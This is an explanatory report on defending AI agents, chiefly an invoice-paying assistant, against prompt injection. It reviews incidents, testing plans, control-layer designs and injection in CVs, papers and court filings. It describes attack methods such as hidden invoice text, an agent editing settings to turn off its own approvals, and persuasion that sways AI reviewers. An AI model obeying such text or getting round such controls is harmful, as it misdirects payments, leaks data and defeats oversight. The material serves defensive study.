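The expected number of hijacks in a year is the number of hostile documents received that year multiplied by the share that succeed. If the company receives ten hostile invoices a month and 0.2% succeed, the rate for Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, it should expect 120 × 0.002 = 0.24 hijacks a year, or about one every four years. At 3%, close to the single-attempt rate for GPT 5.6 Sol, it should expect 3.6 a year. The chance of at least one hijack in a year is about 21% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher rate.

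The choice of model therefore changes the expected number of hijacks by a factor of 15, but the assumed number of hostile invoices could easily be wrong by more than that. If one invoice in 100,000 is hostile instead of one in 1,000, even the weaker model would be hijacked only once in about 28 years. If a gang targets the company and sends 500 hostile invoices in a month, even the stronger model can be expected to fail once that month.

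The calculation also treats the invoices as independent, but real attacks won't be. Anthropic points out in the July card that one malicious text can compromise any agent that reads it. A criminal who finds wording that works will use it again, on the same company and on others with the same model. An average of 0.24 hijacked payments a year could therefore mean many years with none and then a dozen in one week. The company should consider what a run of successful attacks would cost as well as the yearly average. That cost depends mostly on what the control layer would let through, since a hijacked assistant that can't pay unknown accounts can do far less harm.

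### Attacks outside the laboratory

Little evidence exists on how many hostile documents are in circulation. Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for text aimed at AI systems, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Much of what they found was harmless or commercial, such as pranks, requests not to summarise a page, and text meant to make an assistant recommend a business. A smaller group of pages carried instructions meant to steal data or destroy files, mostly by crude methods. This malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

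The study counts attempts, so it doesn't show whether any agent obeyed an injection. The same is true of Zscaler's discovery of sites with hidden requests for cryptocurrency aimed at agents. A crawl of public pages also can't reach private email, where the invoices are. The company could get a better estimate from its own archive by comparing the text that software extracts from each old invoice with the text visible on the page, then checking any large differences. This would miss hostile instructions in visible text, so the count would be a minimum.

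Hidden instructions have worked against well-known products, though most of the public examples are demonstrations by researchers. The best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material and send private data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got around Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

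EchoLeak therefore shows that theft was possible in a widely used product, but is not evidence that a theft took place. The flaw in Copilot Cowork that Willison described is the same kind of evidence. An incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, involved an actual theft. The researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that an outsider could take over the AI system that sorted Cline's public bug reports by writing a suitable report, and could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Within days, someone had used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version, which was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. That version installed another AI agent on users' machines without asking, and could have installed something much more harmful.

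Few cases like Cline's have become public. Attackers may still find ordinary fraud easier, such as sending a fake invoice with no hidden text. Victims also have little reason to announce a loss, and a company that doesn't log what its agent read may never learn why a payment went to the wrong account. The lack of reported losses is therefore weak evidence that hidden instructions rarely succeed, especially as companies give more agents the power to make payments.

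### Testing one's own system

Published figures can help a company choose a model. They can't tell it how its own assistant will behave, with its own instructions, tools and documents, so it has to test the whole system. For the invoice assistant, a reasonable plan would go like this:

1. Build a copy of the system with the same model version, settings and tools, but connect the payment tool to a dummy ledger.
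2. Write down what an attacker would want, using the inventory of what the system touches. Examples are a payment to a new account, a match for goods that never arrived, and another supplier's prices in a payment reference.
3. Put test instructions everywhere an outsider's text can end up, including the email, the attachment, a scanned image and the notes on a purchase order.
4. Let ordinary software judge the outcome by comparing the tool calls with the correct ones. The assistant's own account of what it did is not good evidence.
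5. Attack each scenario at least ten times, and record both the share of attempts and the share of scenarios that succeed.
6. Run everything with the safeguards on and again with them off. The second result shows how much the company depends on a filter that an attacker may learn to avoid.
7. Give skilled people a fixed amount of time, perhaps two weeks, to attack the system and revise their attempts after each result. At least some of them should come from outside the team that built it.
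8. Mix in several hundred genuine invoices. An assistant that rejects everything unusual will have a perfect security score and be useless.

The developers should fix whatever the test finds. But if they adjust the system until it passes the same scenarios, the next score will be a poor estimate of how often hidden instructions succeed. The company should keep a set of scenarios that the developers never see and use it only for the final measurement.

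The number of scenarios the company needs depends on what it wants to claim. By the rule of three, 100 scenarios without a success support a rate below 3%, 300 support 1%, and 1,500 support 0.2%. A single success in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the finance director will tolerate one hijack in ten years and the company receives 120 hostile invoices a year, the rate must stay below about 0.08%. Showing that would take about 3,600 different scenarios without a success. Few companies will write that many, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of attack they had thought of. Such testing is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for proving that few remain. When the tolerable rate is that low, the company also has to rely on limits on what the assistant can do.

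The system owner should decide before the test which results would stop the launch, because it is easy to explain away a failure afterwards. For example, the owner might send the design back if even one attempt in thousands leads to a payment to an account outside the supplier register. The limit could be looser for wrong matches that a clerk would catch. The test report should state the model version, the surface, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the type of attacker beside every rate, since the rate is hard to interpret without them.

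A change of model should always trigger a retest, even when the developer recommends the upgrade. Opus 4.8 did worse than 4.7 in some settings, and Opus 5.5 improved on tool results but got worse on pasted text. Changing how much a model reasons also affects the results. Letting Opus 4.8 reason at length cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser without safeguards, the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). Switching reasoning off to save money therefore changes a system's security in a direction the team can't predict without testing.

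The company should also retest when it adds a tool or a source of documents, changes how documents enter the prompt, or alters a filter. A newly published attack on a similar product or a suspected hijack in the company's own logs is also a good reason to retest. The automated scenarios are cheap enough to run after every such change. Human attackers cost more, and using them once a year may be enough if nothing important has changed. If the system can release payments, though, it would be sensible to bring them back whenever the company replaces the model.

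## Putting a control layer between the model and its tools

A control layer has to stop harmful tool calls whatever caused them. Microsoft warns that a model's own mistake can cause anything an injection can, so the checks can't depend on the model behaving well.

Engineers split the work into two parts, and *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* gives the usual names for them. The policy decision point compares a request with explicit rules and reaches a verdict. The policy enforcement point puts that verdict into effect. When the invoice assistant tries to make a payment, this happens:

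1. The model writes a tool call, for example to pay $3,200 to supplier 4471 for order 9035.
2. The enforcement point catches the call before it reaches the payment software and passes it to the decision point.
3. The decision point looks up the supplier and the order in the company's own records and applies the rules. It is ordinary software, so the same call and the same records always produce the same verdict.
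4. The enforcement point runs the call, holds it or refuses it. If it doesn't run the call, it informs the model, which might otherwise carry on as if the money had gone out.

The layer is useless if an action can bypass it or if the agent can change the layer's settings. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes how GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, could turn off its own approval requirement. It needed the user's approval to run commands but could freely edit project files, including the one that held the setting for turning approvals off. An instruction hidden in source code could make the agent change that setting and then run a command without approval. The invoice company should therefore keep its rules, supplier register and order records where the assistant can't write to them.

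Rules written into the prompt are no substitute for a control layer. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure is somewhat harsh, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission on the grounds that an agent working alone could grant its own request. But the models were also inconsistent, with repeated runs of the same case agreeing only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

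### Allow-lists and spending limits

The simplest rules list acceptable tools, recipients and amounts, such as the limits of $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day. They guarantee that no call outside the list runs, whatever the invoice contains. They are also cheap and fast to run. Jing's rule-based gate used no tokens and took 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision when its log was empty, while asking a language model cost $0.22 per decision on average.

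The guarantee covers only what the rules mention. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a layer of rules by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's actions, as if the model always obeyed the attacker. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy didn't list a dangerous combination of actions. Attackers can also use up a limit and block legitimate actions. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected call uses up an agent's fixed allowance of calls before the real one. Similarly, a daily spending limit caps theft, but an attacker who exhausts it also stops that day's legitimate payments.

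A person can list the permitted tools for a process that never changes, but a general-purpose agent gets a new task each time. Some designs therefore ask a language model to choose the tools based on the user's request, before it reads anything else. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. Risk remains when the user's task needs a tool that an attacker would also use, such as the payment tool needed to pay a bill.

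### Withdrawing tools after untrusted reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The most direct way to achieve this is to disable the dangerous tools as soon as the agent opens the first untrusted document, which also implements the privilege-drop rule.

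Dongol proved with a computer proof checker that if the software removes every tool an injection could call, and no later step gives those tools back, hidden instructions can't make the agent do or reveal anything that an agent immune to them wouldn't. This holds for any model. But the agent can no longer pay even a legitimate bill, because it has to read the bill first.

When an agent locks and unlocks its tools also matters. An agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then locks its tools can leak the secret before the lock. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent handles documents in a loop and gets its tools back for each new one. This is unsafe because the previous document is still in the text that the model processes, but starting a fresh session for every document makes it safe. An invoice assistant that works through a day's post in one session has the same flaw, since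 text in the first invoice can affect how it handles the fortieth. Using a new session for each invoice is an easy improvement under any design.

### One model reads, another plans

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps the tools available but hides the untrusted text from the model that controls them. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the documents. Ordinary software passes values between them. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, the quarantined model might find an email address in a document, which the software stores as, say, VAR1. The privileged model can then request an email to VAR1 without seeing the address, which the software fills in when it makes the call.

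This guarantees that a document can't affect which tools are called, provided that no untrusted text reaches the planner, but the document can still affect the values passed to those tools. If it contains a criminal's address, VAR1 will contain that address too. And if the quarantined model can also see private data, a hidden instruction may make it copy that data into an answer that the planner then sends out. So each invoice should go to a quarantined model that sees only that invoice.

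An attacker can exploit a quarantined model even if it can only answer yes or no. Dongol considers a support desk where the model sees a customer's email and the correct credential, and decides whether they match. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can write text that makes the model answer yes. In recorded games of Tensor Trust, where players guard accounts with prompts, one short phrase opened 43 accounts this way. Dongol selected these accounts because the phrase worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The fix is to have the model only extract the credential from the email, and let ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

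In the strictest form of this design, the planner handles only hidden values, which no model reads. Costa and colleagues found no genuine injection that got past this design, even without further rules. But with GPT-4o, the protected agent completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the task type, compared with 70% to 99% for an unprotected agent.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends the dual-model pattern. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything untrusted arrives. For an invoice, the program might open the email, have the quarantined model extract the supplier and amount, and make one payment. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the rules before making it.

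An instruction in the invoice can't add a payment, because the program is already written and contains only one. It could still change a value within that payment, which the tracking guards against. For example, a rule can require the account number to come from the supplier register, and the interpreter will then refuse a number that came from an email. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully protects both the choice of tool calls and the flow of data between them, assuming the tools do nothing beyond their stated function.

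The planner also has to know what each tool's output will look like, since it writes the program before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add descriptions of every output format before agents could do useful work this way. Writing these descriptions is a modest job that a company does once. A harder limitation to accept is that the plan can't depend on what the documents contain, so the planner can't write one in advance for a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for".

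In the tests for *CapLite* (2026), which used small language models, CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks, but it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. Agents that operate a screen need even more text, because the planner relies on written descriptions of what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that output over its whole test grew from 13,000 tokens to 456,000 with defences, though the defended runs may have included repeated attempts.

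The invoice company can avoid much of this overhead. Every invoice goes through the same steps, so a programmer can write the program once and no model has to plan them. The company then needs only the quarantined reader and the checks.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is an older security technique that labels data and carries the labels over to anything derived from it. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the technique to agents. One label records the data's integrity, meaning whether it is trusted, and another records who may read it.

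The rule for combining data is always to take the more restrictive label. Anything derived from both T and U data is U. If accounts and purchasing may read an order, and accounts and the supplier may read an invoice, then only accounts may read a note that draws on both:

{accounts, purchasing} ∩ {accounts, supplier} = {accounts}

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the policy for that tool. Two policies cover most cases. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted text. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read everything in it.

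FIDES hides untrusted data from the planner, as CaMeL does, but lets the planner look at it when necessary. Once the planner looks, its whole conversation becomes untrusted and it can't use tools that require trust. A middle option is to restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or picking from a short list. An attacker can influence such an answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so the policy may accept it. This would suit a question like whether an email contains an invoice or a reminder, but not one whose answer releases money, as the support desk example shows.

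With its policies on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated them. Three attacks succeeded under the benchmark's own scoring, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. They discounted some cases because the attack only changed the wording of a message, so a count of zero doesn't mean that hidden text had no influence. Without the policy checks, the same planner let through 21 attacks, because nothing stopped it from looking at hidden data and acting on it. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so the protection is lost if an employee pastes a supplier's message into an order's notes and the software labels the notes as trusted.

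### Separating preparation from release

Companies have long barred the person who prepares a payment from also releasing it. Jing applies this separation of duties to agents. A planner drafts an action, a gate applies the rules, an executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log later.

The approval is tied to the exact content of the action and works only once. Jing added both features after tests exposed flaws in early versions. In one version, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace it, and have the executor run the replacement. In another, it could reuse an old approval. Dongol's proofs also support approving one exact call, which blocks injected calls that a general approval of the tool could let through. The approval for an invoice should therefore name the supplier, account, amount and order.

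Jing tested the system on a Windows computer with 117 commands disguised to get around its rules. With no control, 98.3% succeeded. The four roles cut this to 30.8%, and running everything inside the operating system's own sandbox cut it to 7.7% but also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Most of these attacks were forbidden commands or file paths written in an unusual form. A payment request with a few fixed fields gives an attacker far fewer ways to do this, so attacks on an invoice system should succeed less than 7.7% of the time.

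The design assumes that the roles are independent. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, a person can't approve their own request, but agents can approve each other's. Two copies of one model that read the same invoice under different names would offer little separation.

### Holding actions until more is known

A gate that must decide immediately will sometimes have too little information. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding agent follows a setup guide from the web and installs a small script. Legitimate guides also call for this, so the attack becomes visible only when the script runs and tries to send out a private key.

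KAIROS releases, refuses or defers each action. When it defers, it writes file changes to a copy and holds outgoing requests while the agent continues with a stand-in reply, then decides before anything becomes permanent. If it refuses, it discards the copy and tells the agent, but the agent's own text may still contain the stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer to a request, KAIROS decides on that request immediately.

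KAIROS guarantees that nothing leaves the sandbox unless it releases it, even if an attacker completely controls the agent. It is less certain to release the right things. It treats a value as trusted if the same value appears in a trusted source, so it can't distinguish an attacker's copy of a known account number from the real one.

Nobody can roll back a bank transfer, so for invoices this design means holding payments and sending them later. The company could release each day's payments at four o'clock, after software has checked them as a group. That check could catch a supplier who appears nine times in one day, even if each invoice looks normal on its own.

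Hempel and colleagues compared several designs on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and nobody available to approve blocked actions. One of the designs, Progent, uses rules that a language model derives from each task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| A model that screens incoming text | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
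| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS, refusing whatever its rules don't clear | about 2.7% | 42.7% |
| KAIROS, with a second model deciding those cases | 2.7% | 85.1% |

KAIROS used 17.7% more tokens than an unprotected agent when there was no attack and 33.6% more under attack. Its results were worse on harder tests. When it protected a different agent, GPT-4o-mini, an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. On open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its work with KAIROS and 55.5% without it.

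### An invoice with changed bank details

Suppose a criminal has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. The criminal sends an invoice for a real order and the right amount, but with a new account number and hidden text to make the model accept it. A company that combines the simpler designs would handle it like this:

1. Software opens the email in a fresh session and labels everything in it as untrusted.
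2. A model with no tools fills in a form with five fields: supplier, invoice number, order number, amount and account. The hidden text may affect any of them, but it can't add a sixth field or call a tool.
3. Ordinary software prepares the payment. It takes the destination account from the supplier register and uses the number on the invoice only for comparison.
4. The decision point checks that the order is open and belongs to this supplier, that the amount fits the order and the spending limits, and that the two account numbers match. They don't, so the verdict is to hold the payment.
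5. An employee contacts the supplier using details that the company already had. If the change is real, someone with the authority to do so updates the register, for which the assistant has no tool.

The hidden text might instead make the model report the old account number. The numbers would then match and the money would go to the supplier's real account, so the criminal would gain nothing. If the numbers differ, holding the payment is better than refusing it, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

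All of this protection depends on the register. If the criminal can add the new account to it another way, such as through a form for updating supplier details, every check above will pass.

### What still gets through

A system can be immune to hidden instructions and still pay a fraudulent invoice. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but reads documents only as data, never obeying instructions in them. The agent passes if it does only what the reference agent could also do after reading some document that an attacker might write. An agent that obeys an instruction to change the payee therefore passes, because the reference agent would make the same payment if an invoice openly named the criminal as payee. Only a check against the company's own records catches both the injected instruction and the openly fraudulent invoice.

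Dongol also points out that a list of approved payees doesn't stop a second payment to a payee on it. Suppose the company has ordered $12,000 of parts in four deliveries of $3,000, and has received and paid for one. A hidden instruction then leads the model to request another $3,000 payment to the same supplier. Every rule so far allows it, because the supplier is in the register, the amount is under $5,000, and $9,000 of the order is still open. Checking for repeated invoice numbers might not help, because the model read the number from the invoice and could have got a false one. A rule that total payments may not exceed the value of goods received would block the payment, as long as warehouse staff keep that record and the assistant can't alter it.

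In such a case, the money goes to a known supplier, so the company has a good chance of getting it back. The remaining attacks mostly benefit dishonest suppliers or someone who controls a supplier's bank account.

Fixed rules also do little to protect the model's judgement. Qu and colleagues found that none of the rule-based designs they reviewed, including CaMeL and Progent, prevents a document from biasing an assessment, because a biased assessment needs no forbidden tool call. These designs also depend on the tools being trustworthy. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The control layer can inspect the model's call to such a tool but may not be able to inspect what the tool then does.

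### A second model as a guard

Many companies use another language model or a trained classifier to look for attacks. Such a guard has to read the attacker's text, which can affect its answer, so it gives weaker assurance than a fixed rule, such as one that compares an account number with a register. The earlier results on adaptive attacks included guards of this kind.

How well a guard works also depends heavily on the models. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested injected text that resembled ordinary material from the same field. A defence that halved the attacks' success rate on Claude Haiku could be useless on Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the prompt-based defences removed the risk in financial tasks. Rewording documents before the agent read them worked better than the guard model Llama Guard 4, but Llama Guard 4 was tested on a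 small sample.

Multiplying the assistant's failure rate by the guard's gives the combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. In that case, if the assistant obeys 2% of hidden instructions and the guard misses 10%, the combined rate is 0.2%. But an attacker who finds text that fools both could succeed up to 2% of the time, the same rate as with no guard.

A guard can still be worth having. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared defences on a set of new attack cases, 17.5% of which succeeded without any defence. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injected text, reduced this to 7.5%, with 90% of tasks completed. CaMeL reduced it to 2.5%, but with only 27.5% completed. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 40 cases, so the difference between 7.5% and 2.5% could be two attacks. A guard may also catch some attempts to bias the model's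 judgement, which the fixed rules miss entirely.

KAIROS shows a sensible place for a second model. The rules decide first, and they settled 83% of the agent's actions when there was no attack. The second model sees only the actions the rules deferred. It can't overturn a refusal, and if it crashes or gives an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run. The second model raised the share of completed tasks from 42.7% to 85.1% with no measurable increase in successful attacks. Some of the rewritten attacks got past it in tasks where the user had asked the agent to follow a document's instructions. A company that wants to be certain about payments to unknown accounts should therefore make the rules refuse them or send them to a person instead of the second model.

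### What current products offer

Information-flow control has moved from research into a product. Microsoft announced in May, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES passes its labels automatically from one tool call to the next. Amazon documents policies for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites pages on the policies' core concepts, guardrails and temporal policies.

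Coding agents mostly rely on simpler divisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking the user but asks before using others. After the flaw that let Copilot switch off its approvals, the editor began to ask before the agent changes the settings files.

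Customers may not use the strong design a product offers. According to Microsoft, most agents in production still depend on a defensive prompt or a home-made allow-list. A company that buys an invoice assistant should ask where the decision point is, who can edit its rules, and whether every tool call goes through it.

### Do strict rules make agents useless?

The figures above support this objection. CaMeL and the strict version of KAIROS completed about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defences and found that most can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read, and that 33 need extra computation.

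Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Tests count a task as failed if a strict agent would have needed permission, but treat everything the unprotected agent does as approved. In practice, many companies require a person to approve each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore required every consequential action to be either approved or cleared by a rule, and counted the tasks an agent finished without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and tries to work within them, finished 59.1%. Fixed rules also cut the number of approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the share of tasks completed.

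This answer works for a company that would otherwise ask a person each time. It doesn't help one that would otherwise let the agent act freely, since some tasks will still fail under the rules. Better models may complete more tasks, because many failures come from planners that mishandle hidden values. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed under its rules rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better still. But even a better planner can't complete a task that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and doing what it said, which the rules exist to prevent.

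Securing an agent doesn't have to take more computing. CapLite let through no attacks in its tests and used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent. Under attack, it completed about 29% of tasks, compared with 40.6% for Progent, but Progent let through 676 attacks.

Strict rules make the system only slightly less useful to the invoice company, because the steps are the same every time and none of them requires following instructions in the document. However, employees have to review the legitimate invoices that fail a check. If 2% of the 10,000 monthly invoices do, that is 200 reviews a month, or about ten per working day, compared with almost 500 a day if employees had to approve every payment.

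## Protecting decisions that rely on the model's reading

A control layer checks tool calls, so it can't protect a system that makes none. Many organisations use a model only to read documents, for example to summarise bids, score CVs or rank grant applications. People then decide, often without opening most of the originals. An applicant who can change the summary or the score may therefore be able to change the decision without attacking anything else.

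The reading can go wrong in two ways. The model may obey a hidden instruction, as in the example from David C of a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate. Or it may obey nothing and still judge badly, because someone has crafted the content to tilt its judgement, perhaps by boasting or by hiding a list of skills the candidate lacks. Qu and colleagues define the missing protection, which they call judgment integrity, with a short formula. Let J(q, d) be the model's verdict on question q after reading document d, and let δ be an addition that wouldn't change a correct reader's answer. The system has judgment integrity if, for every such δ,

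J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Irrelevant text in a document should not affect the score a model gives it. A model breaks this rule if it obeys an instruction in the document or gives a higher score because the document praises itself. One test is to add something irrelevant to a document and see whether the score changes. It isn't always obvious what counts as irrelevant, though. For example, clear writing is a fair reason to prefer one paper over another.

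### Hidden text in real documents

The best data come from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instruction but listed extra skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some of the CVs date from 2019, when the hidden text was presumably aimed at keyword search. The study didn't examine whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

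The true share of CVs with hidden text could be well above 1%. In one comparison, two detectors flagged 878 CVs between them and passed 61,151. The researchers checked 100 of those that passed and found no hidden text. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the passed CVs, or about 1,800, could still contain it.

Academic authors have tried the same thing on peer reviewers who give manuscripts to a chatbot. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, Nikkei Asia found hidden requests for positive reviews in preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries in July 2025. One author defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers. Zhicheng Lin, who identified 18 affected manuscripts, rejected this defence because the hidden prompts told the model to praise the paper, while a trap would tell it not to review the paper at all.

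Two courts have punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in their filings. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers about US$16,000 for hidden text telling its AI system, Galileu, to treat their filing lightly. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* recounts that Galileu flagged the text before the model processed it. In Connecticut, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, hid white text in his filings telling any AI model to agree with him, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The state's courts don't use AI to review filings, and someone at the court noticed the text by eye. The judge still made Elliott file on paper from then on. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, he held that the attempt deserves a sanction even if no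 AI tool ever reads the text. The news site 404 Media also tried the motion on ChatGPT, and its response was unfavourable. The Insider's Russian-language report adds that ChatGPT, when asked, described the hidden text as a reason to doubt the filer's good faith.

There seems to be no public case of a bidder winning a tender by hiding instructions for the model to favour its bid or ignore the others. Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making* describes this only as a scenario. The nearest real practice is in marketing, where Microsoft found 31 companies hiding prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, as PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports. In these prompts, each company told a user's assistant to remember it as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A buyer who later asks that assistant for suppliers may get a list biased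 toward that company.

### How far the text shifts scores

Hidden instructions in CVs still work on some 2026 models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put such instructions in synthetic CVs and tested four open-weight models. Without protection, three of the four often obeyed. The researchers then warned the models that the CV was only data and replaced its spaces with a marker. At best, marking the CV as data in this way cut obedience from about 96% to under 6%. It worked well for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B.

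Plain praise in a document can sway a model as much as an instruction. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to one of ten CVs and had models rank all ten for an IT support job. When the candidates were equally qualified, praise moved the candidate up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, and an instruction moved the candidate up 4.1. A candidate who starts at a random place among ten can gain at most 4.5 places on average, so praise took the candidate nearly to the top. With GPT-4o-mini, praise moved the candidate up only 0.6 places, and the instruction 2.4.

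Real differences between candidates reduced the effect of praise but didn't remove it. In a pool where half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, praise still lifted a less experienced candidate by 3.0 places with DeepSeek-V3.2. The advantage faded as more candidates used the same trick and was nearly gone once 80% did. Both models are now old, and the CVs were almost identical, which gives a single sentence unusual weight.

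Early tests of prompt injection in academic papers gave conflicting results. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reported acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many of the models accepted over 95% of papers without an attack. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested prompts from real preprints on two papers and found no clear effect, because GPT-4o already rated both at 8 or higher. These models were already so generous that an attack could do little to improve a paper's result.

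A larger experiment from August 2026, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested persuasion without any instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of 120 conference submissions in different styles while keeping its methods and results. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed every version. Putting more emphasis on the comparisons a paper already reported raised its average score by as much as 0.93 points, and making its claims of novelty more cautious lowered it by as much as 0.73. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to style. The rewriters could change captions and tables as well as prose, so some of the gain may be a fair reward for clearer presentation.

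Choosing a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that models that are better at picking out stronger candidates are not necessarily more stable when the same qualifications appear in a different form.

Models from 2026 therefore still show both failures, though none of these tests covered GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. The falling success rates of attacks in tests of agents suggest that the newest models will obey fewer hidden instructions. There is less reason to expect them to resist persuasion, because a model must consider a document's claims to judge it.

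In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built an assistant that summarises and checks applications to town aid schemes, then prepares a proposal for a case officer. They tested attacks on it with four models. Combining their defences cut the overall attack success rate from 15.8% to 2.3%, but barely reduced attacks that falsified the summary. Marking the untrusted text, much as Roy and colleagues did, also reduced the share of legitimate cases the assistant got entirely right from 80.5% to 59.0%. Simple delimiters reduced it by only 2.5 percentage points. An organisation should measure this loss of accuracy on its own documents before it adopts such a defence.

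### Giving the model only the visible page

A PDF can contain text that never appears on the page. Software can avoid reading it by turning each page into an image and extracting the words with optical character recognition (OCR). Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* advertises this as a protection in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. OCR makes mistakes, particularly with tables and columns, and it may pick up faint text that a person would overlook. Elliott pointed out that light grey text on paper could still get through the court's scanner.

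Comparing a file's visible text with its stored text could reveal hostile invoices in an archive, and it also works on CVs. Zhang and colleagues built a cheap detector that looks for tiny or background-coloured text and sends only suspicious excerpts to a language model. It took 1.35 seconds and about $0.0001 per CV, and an estimated 86% of its flags were correct. A second detector compared the whole page image with the extracted text. About 93% of its flags were correct, but it took 25 seconds per CV and cost 134 times as much. Ordinary injection detectors did badly. PromptArmor caught only 7 of 100 CVs with hidden text, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a CV.

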